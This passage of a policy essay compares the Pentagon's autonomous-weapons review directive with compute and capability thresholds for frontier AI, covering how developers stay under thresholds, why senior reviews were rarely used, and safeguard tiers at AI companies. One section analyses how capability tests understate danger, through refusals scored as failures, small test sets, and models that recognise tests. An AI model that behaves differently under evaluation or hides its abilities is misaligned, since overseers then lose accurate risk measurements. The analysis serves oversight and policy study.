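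They also see a role for risk estimates in individual decisions. If a model's estimated risk is too high, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could be able to veto the release. This would help when a capability threshold is in the wrong place or out of date.

Applied to the directive, the proposal would keep the functional trigger and use risk to set its boundaries. The Pentagon already seems to do this roughly, since its exemptions take some account of harm, but the directive gives no calculation to support the exemptions. With a record of accidents and near misses, like the one in the Senate committee's draft defense bill, officials could use evidence to adjust those boundaries.

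The Pentagon could also require senior review for weapons that don't choose their own targets but have a very high estimated risk. Autonomous weapons would still need review by the three officials, however low their estimated risk. In the screening example, adding even the badly biased risk estimates to the functional trigger would catch another 0.285 dangerous systems on average, if the two triggers make their mistakes independently. This would require about four more reviews, costing $8 million, and prevent about $71 million in losses.

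### Are weapons and AI models too different to compare?

Horowitz and Kahn also hold that the debates over autonomous weapons and frontier AI safety "are about different problems." They have a point about the technology, since a weapon in the field needs narrow software with clear limits that can run on the weapon itself. They don't yet see how a large language model would make autonomous weapons more useful, and they expect it would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that a weapon works.

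The problems overlap more in planning and command. According to Just Security, Scale AI promotes a form of "agentic warfare" in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out multi-step tasks alongside human staff. It is unclear how the directive's definitions would apply to such agents.

The argument about incentives applies even where the technology differs. An army program and an AI company both know their own product best and benefit from a low risk estimate, so neither should be able to avoid scrutiny by producing one. The objection does count against copying the Pentagon's trigger itself, because a general-purpose model has no single property equivalent to target selection.

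The designers of a munition can list its intended targets and the places where it will operate, and the Pentagon's AI principles rely on such lists. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model will do, so AI companies need a separate trigger for each dangerous ability. Each added trigger increases the chance of a false alarm. If three independent triggers each flag 10% of safe models, 27% of them will face a review.

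Capability triggers may also stop distinguishing between leading models. Once every leading model has the dangerous capability, the threshold requires a review of all of them. That may still be reasonable, since there are few such models and the possible losses are large, but a regulator could get the same result with a simpler rule.

Refusing a general-purpose model also means losing more benefits. If the Pentagon turns down the tank-hunting munition, it loses a way to attack tanks. An AI model that could help terrorists make a toxin might also help scientists develop a drug, as Koessler and colleagues note, so blocking it could delay medicines. Reviewers of AI models would therefore have more reason to approve a release with conditions, such as limiting some abilities to vetted laboratories. In the screening formula, the benefits lost when reviewers wrongly delay or refuse a model would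 be part of c.

The other large difference is that the Department of Defense applies the directive only to its own organizations, while a government reviewing frontier AI would be reviewing private companies. A company that builds an autonomous drone with its own money doesn't need the three officials' approval until the Pentagon wants to develop or field it, and the Pentagon can then refuse by not buying it. A government that stops an AI company from releasing a model is taking a product away from the company and its customers, so it would need a law, and the company would probably expect reasons and a right of appeal.

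The Pentagon also has more access to the systems it reviews than the government has to frontier AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts AI developers, who oversee their own safety, with weapons contractors, who have staff from the Defense Contract Management Agency inside their plants. Under the proposal, federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and required safeguards for each level, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, giving the government some of the access the Pentagon already gets as a customer.

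But the Pentagon is not a neutral reviewer either. It wants the weapons it reviews, and the executive branch can rewrite the directive, as the White House ordered in June. This makes the directive more like an AI company's own safety framework than a law on frontier AI. The company also reviews systems it wants to use or sell, under rules it can change itself, while a developer that dislikes a law has to persuade legislators to amend it.

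## Staying outside the trigger: how thresholds are gamed

Under a functional trigger, a program has little reason to underestimate its risk, but it does have a reason to keep its product outside the trigger. It can do this by changing the system, its description, or its measurement. Suppose a shipowner has 2,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate to deliver to a port where any load above 500 tonnes needs the harbormaster's approval. The owner could change the system by sending five ships with 400 tonnes each, the description by registering the ship as a naval supply vessel, since naval vessels are exempt, or the measurement by weighing the cargo on a scale that reads low.

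Only using the faulty scale is clearly dishonest. Using five small ships complies with the rule, and it may make the town safer if they arrive in different weeks.

### What "intended" lets through

Weapons programs have the most room to change the description, because a semi-autonomous weapon is one that people *intend* to use only against targets an operator has selected. The physicist Mark Gubrud attacked this category in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2015). A semi-autonomous weapon may do everything an autonomous one does except select the target. The operator can also select targets before the weapon starts looking, so a commander can send it out to hunt for them.

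Gubrud also asked how an operator has to select a target. The 2012 text did not rule out specifying one by name, location, appearance or behavior. The 2023 text rules out selection by type alone but leaves hard cases. "The four trucks at the crossroads" is probably a discrete group. "Whichever truck opens fire first" is a single target, but nobody knows which truck that will be when the weapon takes off.

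Definitions outside the United States have the same problem. According to Sari (2026), most treat the capacity to select and engage targets as the key feature of an autonomous weapon. A narrow reading of "select" would therefore shrink the category almost everywhere. Sari adds that existing autonomous weapons have mostly attacked targets such as missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians, but AI is likely to widen the range of targets.

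A single weapon can also fit several categories. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. It could count as semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous, depending on how its crew uses it.

Human Rights Watch objects that the Pentagon has never said what "appropriate levels of human judgment" are or who determines them. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. That is reasonable for a rule about battlefield conduct, but it also means that a weapons program can call almost any level appropriate without being wrong.

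Human Rights Watch also mentions a criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. Their original description was accurate until the military armed them. The 2023 rule on modified weapons should now cover a similar case if the added weapon can choose its own targets. A bigger gap is that the directive does not bind operators outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones.

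Developers can also avoid review by describing a weapon so that it fits an exemption. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the 2023 exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The army would have to present the robot's gun as a way of protecting the robot, keep an operator watching, and limit it to attacking equipment. The last two conditions restrict how the gun can be used, but "defending" can be stretched to cover a robot that walks toward the enemy and then fires to protect itself.

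Human Rights Watch also fears that damage to bystanders will no longer count as a failure under the 2023 text. The 2012 text defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damaged people or objects nobody meant to target, while the 2023 text refers to force *against* such people or objects. This worry looks overstated, because the new definition expressly includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage."

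### The anti-ship missile

The best-known dispute over the semi-autonomous label is about Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). Gubrud describes a company video in which the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship from the others nearby and plans its final approach, all without contact with a person. At a Pentagon robotics contest in December 2013, Gubrud asked officials whether the missile was classed as autonomous, which would have required senior review. They did not answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

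The case for that label is that the crew has already chosen the ship. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, notes that militaries have fired homing missiles and torpedoes for over 70 years. These weapons generally have a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter, so a person who launches one at a particular target has in effect decided what it will hit. Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz suggested to Gubrud a clearer definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". Gubrud thought this changed little, because even the Terminator would count as semi-autonomous if a person had named its victim.

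The main question is whether a choice made before launch still counts as selecting the target when the missile has to recognize that target by itself. The answer depends heavily on distance. Suppose a missile flies at 950 km/h toward a ship that can travel at 56 km/h (30 knots). If the ship is 20 km away, it can move just over a kilometer before the missile arrives, so it must be within an area of about 4 square kilometers. If it is 370 km away, the flight takes 23 minutes and the ship could be anywhere within about 1,500 square kilometers, along with any other ships in the area. The argument from narrow seekers is therefore strong at short range and weakens as the range grows, unless someone sends the missile updates in flight.

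The directive requires crews to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view, but it sets no minimum. A crew that used the best available tactics would satisfy the wording even if two other ships were usually in view.

Gubrud also points out that the missile must compare its sensor data with a database and compute how well they match. Its designers must choose the score at which it attacks, and they cannot require certainty, because then it would never hit anything. The missile is therefore making a judgment that can be wrong, whatever the crew decided beforehand.

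None of this shows that the Pentagon chose the label to avoid a review. Scharre, who helped write the definition, reads it much as the Pentagon did. But the missile's status depended on how officials interpreted a few words, and outsiders had trouble finding out even what those officials had decided.

Gubrud would drop intention from the definition and count any weapon as autonomous if it operates without further human intervention. Observers could check that by watching a test. But this definition would also cover many ordinary homing missiles, so Gubrud would list the classes to be allowed, with limits on each. Weapons developers could then design systems to fall just within those limits.

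### How the directive guards against relabeling

The directive's main defenses are the rule that a weapon with both modes needs senior review and the duty of commanders to keep each weapon within its exemption. After the first operational tests, testers must also check for "new operating states" added by later software, which could reveal a new autonomous mode.

The rule on mixed weapons is weaker than it looks because the exemption depends on intention. An ability that is in the code but that nobody plans to use may not count as a mode. Preventing its use then depends on the rule for commanders, which is hardest to follow when the ability would be most useful, such as when an enemy jams the radio link and the munition could finish the attack without the link.

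Requiring exemption claims to be documented doesn't prevent wrong ones, but it creates a record that an inspector could later compare with the weapon's design. Wrong claims would be less likely if the people applying the rule understood it. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is a common mistake about the directive, and someone who makes it may assume that any weapon with an operator nearby is semi-autonomous.

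### Proposals to redraw the line

The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 prompted several proposals. One in Just Security would keep the definitions but have the Pentagon spell out how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and which weapons belong in which category, depending on how the military uses them. This would remove some of the freedom to choose how a weapon is described, but would also reveal more to adversaries about how US weapons work.

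Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover software that commands weapons. They would define it as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or directs one. They want to close a real gap, because the present text doesn't settle how to treat, for example, command software that picks 50 vehicles and sends one drone after each. The army could argue that the software is not a weapon, since each drone attacks only the target it was given. A strict reader would answer that the drones and the software together form an autonomous weapon, since no operator selected the targets.

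Armies have good reasons to build such software that are unrelated to avoiding reviews. According to Bondar and Mande, a single strike by a small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people to carry out.

Their proposal is less clear about where the wider definition would stop. They say it would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. They also want the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, and sending far more software to the same three officials would probably slow adoption. Horowitz told NOTUS that the Pentagon had written the current version to adapt to new technologies.

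### The chips built for China

The best-documented case of designing around a threshold in AI involves chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992.

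By early November Nvidia had a substitute, the A800, with the same score but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second, a third below the limit. In 2023 the company did the same with its next chip, modifying the H100 to make the H800.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Processing score | License for China under the 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
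| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | No | No, until April 2025 |

Nvidia did this openly and legally. It told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. This makes the A800's limit more reliable than that of a munition whose autonomous mode is switched off, because a buyer in China could not restore the missing speed with an update.

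The slower links were a handicap for large training runs, which spread a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. But engineers can work around slow links. DeepSeek trained V3, its rival to Llama 3.1 405B, on 2,048 H800s with communication software it wrote for the purpose.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by lowering whichever one mattered less to its customers. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on link speed, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses based on their processing score alone. It also added a limit on density, the score per square millimeter of chip. Without that limit, a manufacturer could have avoided the rule by selling several small chips in place of one large one. A lower tier covered chips below the main limits that had a score of 2,400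 or more and a certain density.

Nvidia then produced the H20, which scored 2,368, or 1.3% below 2,400. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at training, but it had more memory and faster memory, and memory speed is the most important factor when a finished model writes long answers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the H20 needed no license until April 2025, when the government imposed the requirement by letter. Three months later, the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses.

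### More ability from the same training run

An AI developer can stay under a training-compute threshold and still get a more capable model. One method is distillation, in which a strong model writes examples and a smaller one trains on them. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek described training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a high-school mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

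This took very little computation. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ that Alibaba had used to train the original. The two together stay well below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and distillation can use thousands of times less than that. Developers can also distill a competitor's model by sending it huge numbers of questions. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House told agencies to help US companies defend against "malicious distillation attacks".

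A second method is to improve a model through reinforcement learning. Even where a law counts the compute this uses, as California's does, there may be plenty of room under the threshold. After using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, a developer could put another 3 × 10²⁵ into reinforcement learning and stay below 10²⁶. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 shows how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's capabilities.

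The third method is to use more computation after training. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters solves a hard problem in 20% of attempts, and a program can check the answers. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one solution to 89%. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the ten attempts take about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, one 250-millionth of the European threshold. The customer, rather than the developer, may do this long after anyone has checked whether the model crosses a threshold.

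### Tests that find too little

Capability thresholds catch these improvements in principle, but the developer does the measuring and can miss a dangerous ability without falsifying anything. Suppose the threshold is answering half of a set of virology questions correctly. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests turns down 60% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right. If the testers count refusals as failures, the model scores 32% and stays under the threshold. An attacker who got around the refusals would have a model that scores about 80%.

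The number of questions matters too. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and a model's true rate is 60%. The company will declare the threshold crossed only if a model at exactly 50% would have less than a 5% chance of scoring as high. With 20 questions, the model needs at least 15 correct answers and will fall short 87% of the time. With 200 questions, it needs at least 113 and will fall short only about 14% of the time. Requiring strong evidence from a small test therefore favors the developer, even if every step looks like ordinary scientific caution.

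Models that can recognize tests make the results less reliable still. Perplexity is open to similar choices, as Kaplan argued.

### Evasion and ordinary progress

One useful test for gaming is whether the developer would have made the same change without the threshold. Slowing a chip's links has no benefit in itself, so the A800 was clearly a response to the rule. Anthropic's low training totals are different, because training with less compute saves money under any law. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to distill R1.

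It is often unclear whether a single company stayed below a threshold on purpose, but a regulator can look for clustering. If ten companies trained models with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and none with 10.5 × 10²⁵, they would almost certainly be deliberately staying below California's threshold. Ordinary progress should not produce such a gap.

Whether a developer meant to evade the law matters for penalties, because it would be unfair to fine a company for an efficient algorithm, but it matters much less for deciding what to review. A model that could help someone grow a virus is equally dangerous whether its developer kept the compute low to avoid the law or to save money, so a rule that prohibited only deliberate evasion would leave most of the problem in place.

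### Remedies

A catch-all power lets officials cover a system that the written trigger misses. The European Commission can designate smaller models, for example, and the Commerce Department used such a power in its letter about the H20. A catch-all works against all three ways of avoiding review, because officials needn't accept the company's design, label or measurement. But somebody has to notice the system first, and companies can't plan for the decision. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders after the letter. The directive has no explicit catch-all, although the secretary of defense could presumably order a review of any weapon.

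Having several triggers makes it harder to alter a system to avoid review, provided that meeting any one of them is enough. A frontier AI law could cover a model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a score on agreed tests. A distilled model might then stay under the compute threshold but still exceed the test score. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a developer can avoid them by staying under either one. The state does count affiliates' revenue, which prevents a company from escaping by moving its models into a small subsidiary. Exemptions, by contrast, are harder to abuse when they carry extra conditions, such as the Pentagon's condition about urgent or overwhelming attacks on crewed ships.

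Outside testing addresses the gaming of measurements. An independent tester has less reason to count refusals as failures or to stop after 20 questions, although it may depend on the developer for access, as METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic shows. Weapons programs would also need outside checks on how they describe their systems. The Pentagon's working group could inspect a random sample of exemption claims, which programs could not predict, instead of waiting for the services to ask. If 5 of 100 claims were wrong and the group thoroughly examined 20 of the 100, it would have a 68% chance of finding at least one wrong claim.

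Regular revision helps with ordinary technical change more than with deliberate evasion. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it makes sense for the directive to adapt as the technology changes. But even the new yearly reviews may be too slow. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy on military AI could be outdated in six months. Nvidia took about a month to offer the A800, and the Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to respond. Every revision is also a chance to loosen the rule, as the Pentagon did in 2023.

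## What it means when a review is hardly ever used

As of 2019, the date of the last clear public figure, officials had not reviewed any weapons under the directive. If they had reviewed dozens, outsiders could judge from the results how well the directive works.

### The record since 2012

Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) quoted Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith as saying in March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The word "required" does not rule out that a weapon skipped the review under a waiver, a possibility Breaking Defense raised in 2023. But another Breaking Defense article from March 2019 reported that nobody had ever used the waiver.

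The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, according to Human Rights Watch. It inferred this from the lack of public evidence that the United States was developing such weapons, and not from an independent count. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the latest edition of the same document, drops that sentence and says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

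Gregory Allen went further than Smith in a 2022 paper for CSIS, stating that no Pentagon organization "has even tried" to get a weapon through the review.

In 2023 the Pentagon stopped saying whether any weapon had gone through the review. Five days after the department reissued the directive, an official told civil society groups that it could not comment on individual weapons, although staff were constantly discussing which ones the directive covered. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several months of similar refusals, with one exception. At a conference in August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told the outlet, "We have started that process", and suggested that the details were classified.

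That remark is the best public evidence of any reviews since 2019, but it is ambiguous. "Process" could mean that three senior officials were reviewing a weapon, or only that the new working group had begun sorting weapons into categories. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that when the Associated Press asked in November, a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

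Just Security found no reports as of July 2026 that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct Pentagon statement that it had not. It is therefore unknown how many reviews have taken place since March 2019, how many weapons officials have rejected, or how many the services have declared exempt.

### What Congress now asks to see

Congress has used three of its annual defense authorization acts to find out more:

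| Act | What the Pentagon must report to the defense committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | Lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, are reviewing or did not approve, and those with a waiver | By December 31, 2025, then every year until the end of 2029 |
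| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the rationale, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

The annual report is the most useful of these. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) linked the proposal, before it became law, to the Pentagon's silence about which weapons had gone through review. U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* required the first report to cover all earlier periods that the secretary of defense considered relevant, so that report should show whether the count ever rose above zero. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the 2026 provision, adds legal reviews to the report.

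The report must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Three months after the first deadline, the Congressional Research Service described the reporting duty but gave no figures from a report. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary from July (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), also described the duty without giving figures. It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the first report on time or whether the public can read it.

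Even a complete report would leave a large gap, because none of its lists covers exempt weapons. If the army wrongly classified its tank-hunting munition as semi-autonomous, the munition would not appear in the report. Congress could also lose track of long waivers. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has no duty to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, and that later annual reports might not mention a waiver from an earlier year.

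### Five explanations for the zero

Exemptions certainly explain part of why the review is hardly ever used. The Navy's Aegis system, which dates from 1973, can launch interceptors at incoming threats on its own. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships since 1980, also has an automatic mode. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) reports that the Navy recently used it to defend ships in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. These are probably the best-known autonomous weapons in US service, and neither needs the senior review, because both are defensive.

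The review may have been used so rarely because hardly anyone wanted the weapons that required it. Breaking Defense gave that explanation in 2019, after years of hearing officers say that they wanted AI to help soldiers, not replace them. What officers tell a reporter is fairly weak evidence, and the interviews predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where radio jamming gave armies a strong reason to want weapons that work without an operator. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a munition in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself.

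US programs may not have reached the review yet, since research and prototyping come before its first round. Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually need review. Frontier AI is further from that point. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

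The review may also have deterred people. Horowitz argues that myths about the directive, such as the belief that it bans autonomous weapons, became barriers to developing them. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the directive's 2012 version did not explain whom to contact or how to start a review.

Allen and Horowitz disagree about how hard the review is. Allen calls it "incredibly rigorous" and treats the lack of applicants as perhaps the strongest proof. Horowitz calls it "a simple checklist" of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet anyway. They could both be right, because a program might have to gather a lot of evidence to satisfy eleven familiar requirements. But the remedy depends on who is closer to the truth, because better training would help if programs misunderstood the review but would do little if they understood it and found it too much work.

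Some programs may have designed or described their weapons to avoid review. Anduril, a defense company, marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a mission with an operator only supervising, which would make them autonomous. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to attack, which makes them semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. A military worried about hacking or mistaken attacks would want an operator to make that decision even if no review existed, so the requirement alone is poor evidence of avoidance.

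Finally, the Pentagon may have held reviews in secret. If it did so before March 2019, Smith's statement was false, and nothing public suggests it was. Secrecy is more plausible after 2023, because the change from a flat denial to a refusal to comment might mean that there was now something to hide. But a department that wants to protect future secrets has to refuse consistently, even when it has none, so the refusal is weak evidence too.

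Different records would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| No proposals | Plans for new weapons never ask for target selection outside the exempt classes, although the planners know that such weapons are allowed |
| Exemptions | The services have many documented exemption claims, and the weapons match them |
| Avoidance | Early plans include target selection, and later ones remove or rename it after someone mentions the review |
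| Deterrence | Programs abandon weapons that commanders wanted, citing the review or an imaginary ban |
| Secrecy | The classified annex lists reviews that the Pentagon has never disclosed |

The annual report could confirm only the last of these. Its lists might be empty under any of the others, so Congress would also need the exemption files and interviews with program managers.

The 2023 revision offers another test of whether confusion was holding programs back. If it was, requests for review should have risen once the Pentagon provided a flow chart and a working group to consult. But demand was probably rising at the same time, because in August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years. Either the new guidance or Replicator could therefore explain a rise in requests, although a continued absence of requests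 would count against the confusion theory.

Exemptions and low demand are probably the main reasons there were no reviews up to 2019, and confusion probably deterred some of the remaining programs. Deliberate avoidance has the least direct evidence, but it would also be the hardest for outsiders to detect.

### What a count of zero can show

The number of reviews means little without knowing how many weapons should have been reviewed. Suppose each qualifying weapon has a 90% chance of being sent for review, independently of the others. If ten weapons had qualified by 2019, the chance that the services sent none of them would be 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. A count of zero would then be strong evidence that the services were much less careful than we supposed. If no weapons had qualified, the count would be zero however careful the services were.

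Knowing that the review deterred programs wouldn't show whether it worked, either, because that depends on which programs it deterred. Discouraging a munition that would have mistaken farm vehicles for tanks would count as success, even if the reviewers never met. But people may have died because of the review if it discouraged a missile that would have hit fewer bystanders than the one it was meant to replace.

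A review that is hardly ever used sets few precedents, so program managers have to guess at questions such as how far apart tanks can drift before they stop being a specific target group. Managers also cannot find out how long a review usually takes, which makes it hard to fit one into a schedule. That gives them another reason to avoid the review, so it stays unused.

The reviewers get no practice. Under secretaries and vice chairmen serve for only a few years, and an official could leave without ever judging an autonomous weapon. The first difficult case might arrive during a war, when inexperienced reviewers would be under the most pressure to hurry or to seek a waiver. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by rehearsing. The working group might run a mock review of the Phalanx gun, which has been in service for 46 years and could stay in service throughout, to see how long the review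 takes and where the officials disagree.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced, could create the opposite problem. It would require reviews of AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, and approvals would last three years. It would also require senior review of systems that the directive exempts, with some exceptions, including supervised weapons that intercept sudden or overwhelming attacks. The Pentagon would have to report on all this to Congress every year until 2037.

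The Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects in 2023, according to Bajak. If each needed a new review every three years, officials would have to complete about 267 a year, or roughly one every working day. The real number would be lower, because one approval could cover close variants, but the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would still be responsible for far more reviews than anyone has carried out.

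### AI models over the compute thresholds

For frontier AI, the more common problem is that too many models meet the trigger. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024. Many of the training compute figures are estimates, because companies often don't disclose them.

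Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, the figure California and New York use. Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number. Kumar and Manning estimated how much computing power would be available for AI, then divided the training share among models of different sizes, based on how it was divided from 2017 to 2023.

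The lower forecast is easy to check against Epoch's count of 30 models in mid-2025. Two more a month would bring the total to about 114 by the end of 2028, just inside the range. Reaching 200 would take about four a month, which is quite possible because Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models to grow every year.

Their forecast for 10²⁶ looks less reliable. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that, and if other companies are doing the same, the pattern of 2017 to 2023 no longer holds and the forecast is too high. Anthropic's figures also cast some doubt on existing counts, because outside estimates of those figures were generally too high. The European Commission should eventually provide better figures, because it must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

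A moving threshold, which Hooker favors, would keep the workload steadier. If the largest model so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of it would start at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover about 15 models a year. They forecast about 7 a year for a factor of about three, and 21 or 22 for a factor of about 30. These are median estimates with wide ranges. Even 7 a year would give reviewers regular practice, and an office of a few dozen people could probably examine each model closely.

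### The first capability triggers

At first, capability thresholds rarely triggered stronger safeguards. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. It had not established that Opus 4 could do so.

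OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. This was also a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies' next major models received the same treatment:

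| Release in 2025 | Model | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for the first time |
| May 22 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Lower safeguards (ASL-2) |
| July 17 | ChatGPT agent | High, for the first time |
| August 5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 |
| August 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Below High |
| August 7 | GPT-5's reasoning model | High |
| September 29 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 |
| October 15 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lower safeguards (ASL-2) |
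| November 24 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 |

Crossing OpenAI's threshold became routine within three weeks. Anthropic extended its safeguards from the large Opus models to the mid-sized Sonnet in about four months. Haiku and OpenAI's openly downloadable gpt-oss still fell below the thresholds, but a company's best new model would now nearly always need the safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic again judged that its leading model could help someone make a known weapon.

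A new flagship model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities and adds others, while the threshold for review stays the same. Removing a dangerous ability is also harder for an AI developer than for the army, which can have an operator select a munition's targets. This helps explain how the Pentagon's trigger could go unused for years while reviews of frontier models became routine within months.

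Routine use has advantages. Once a company has built filters and security controls, extending them to the next model costs much less than building them did. The company then has less reason to argue that a model falls just short of the threshold, because avoiding the safeguards would save it little. Its staff also get the practice that the Pentagon's reviewers seem to lack.

Senior people may stop paying attention to an alarm that goes off at every launch. Companies could make the existing safeguards standard for leading models and save senior decisions for something new, such as a higher threshold or a proposal to weaken a filter. The directive's rule on modified weapons works similarly. OpenAI's Critical level already provides a second alarm, which the company raised in August 2026 over Astra's hacking ability. Anthropic's November 2026 decision on automated research may also become a standing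 condition, because it depends on the company's overall pace of progress.

AI companies also disclose more about the models that stay below a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety reports for their major releases, including Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, so outsiders can see roughly what share of released models meets the trigger. They can't do this for models that a company uses only internally. For US weapons, outsiders don't even have the total number that the services have considered and declared exempt.

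## Reviews without technical acceptance criteria

When a weapon reaches the three officials, they must decide whether it is good enough to approve. The directive lists many subjects for them to check but rarely sets the standard a weapon must meet.

### Subjects without a pass mark

The officials must verify that a weapon leaves commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no entry for "appropriate levels".

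The wording on testing is similar. Before formal development, the program must have plans to establish the weapon's reliability "to a sufficient standard". The standard rises with the potential consequences of an error, but the text doesn't specify what it is for any given level of consequence. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the text doesn't define either.

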